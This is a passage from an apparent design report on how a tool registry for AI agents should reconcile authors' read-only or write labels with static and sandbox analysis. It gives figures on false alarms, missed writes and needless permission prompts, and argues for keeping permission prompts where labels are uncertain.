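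When the author declares a tool read-only and the analysis finds a write, the registry should show the author the line of code or the recorded request. It shouldn't reject the tool automatically, because the analysis raises false alarms. In the example, 504 of the 639 flagged tools (79%) are harmless. Authors who face unexplained rejections also learn to declare everything. If a sandbox has recorded the tool deleting a file, no further review is necessary.

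Some of these disputes will be about the definition, as with the tool that opened a temporary session. In those cases, the registry should publish its ruling so that later authors and analyses can follow it.

A reviewer's approval of a tool should cover only the version of the code they reviewed. After an update, that approval no longer shows that the label is true. A remote server's code can change without the reviewer seeing it, so keeping the prompt is safer.

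When the author declares a write and the analysis finds none, the host should keep the author's label, because the write may happen in a remote service or a library that the analysis didn't cover. In the example, 285 of the 929 tools in this group really do write. If the host followed the analysis here, those 285 tools would write without a prompt, in addition to the 15 that both the author and the analysis miss. The total would be 300, the same as if it had replaced the authors' labels with inferred ones.

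The registry can still notify the author that a tighter label might fit, as the Solidity compiler does. If authors corrected the labels on all 644 over-declared readers in this group, needless prompts would fall from 700 to 56. The registry would be justified in changing labels without asking authors only if its analysis missed no effects.
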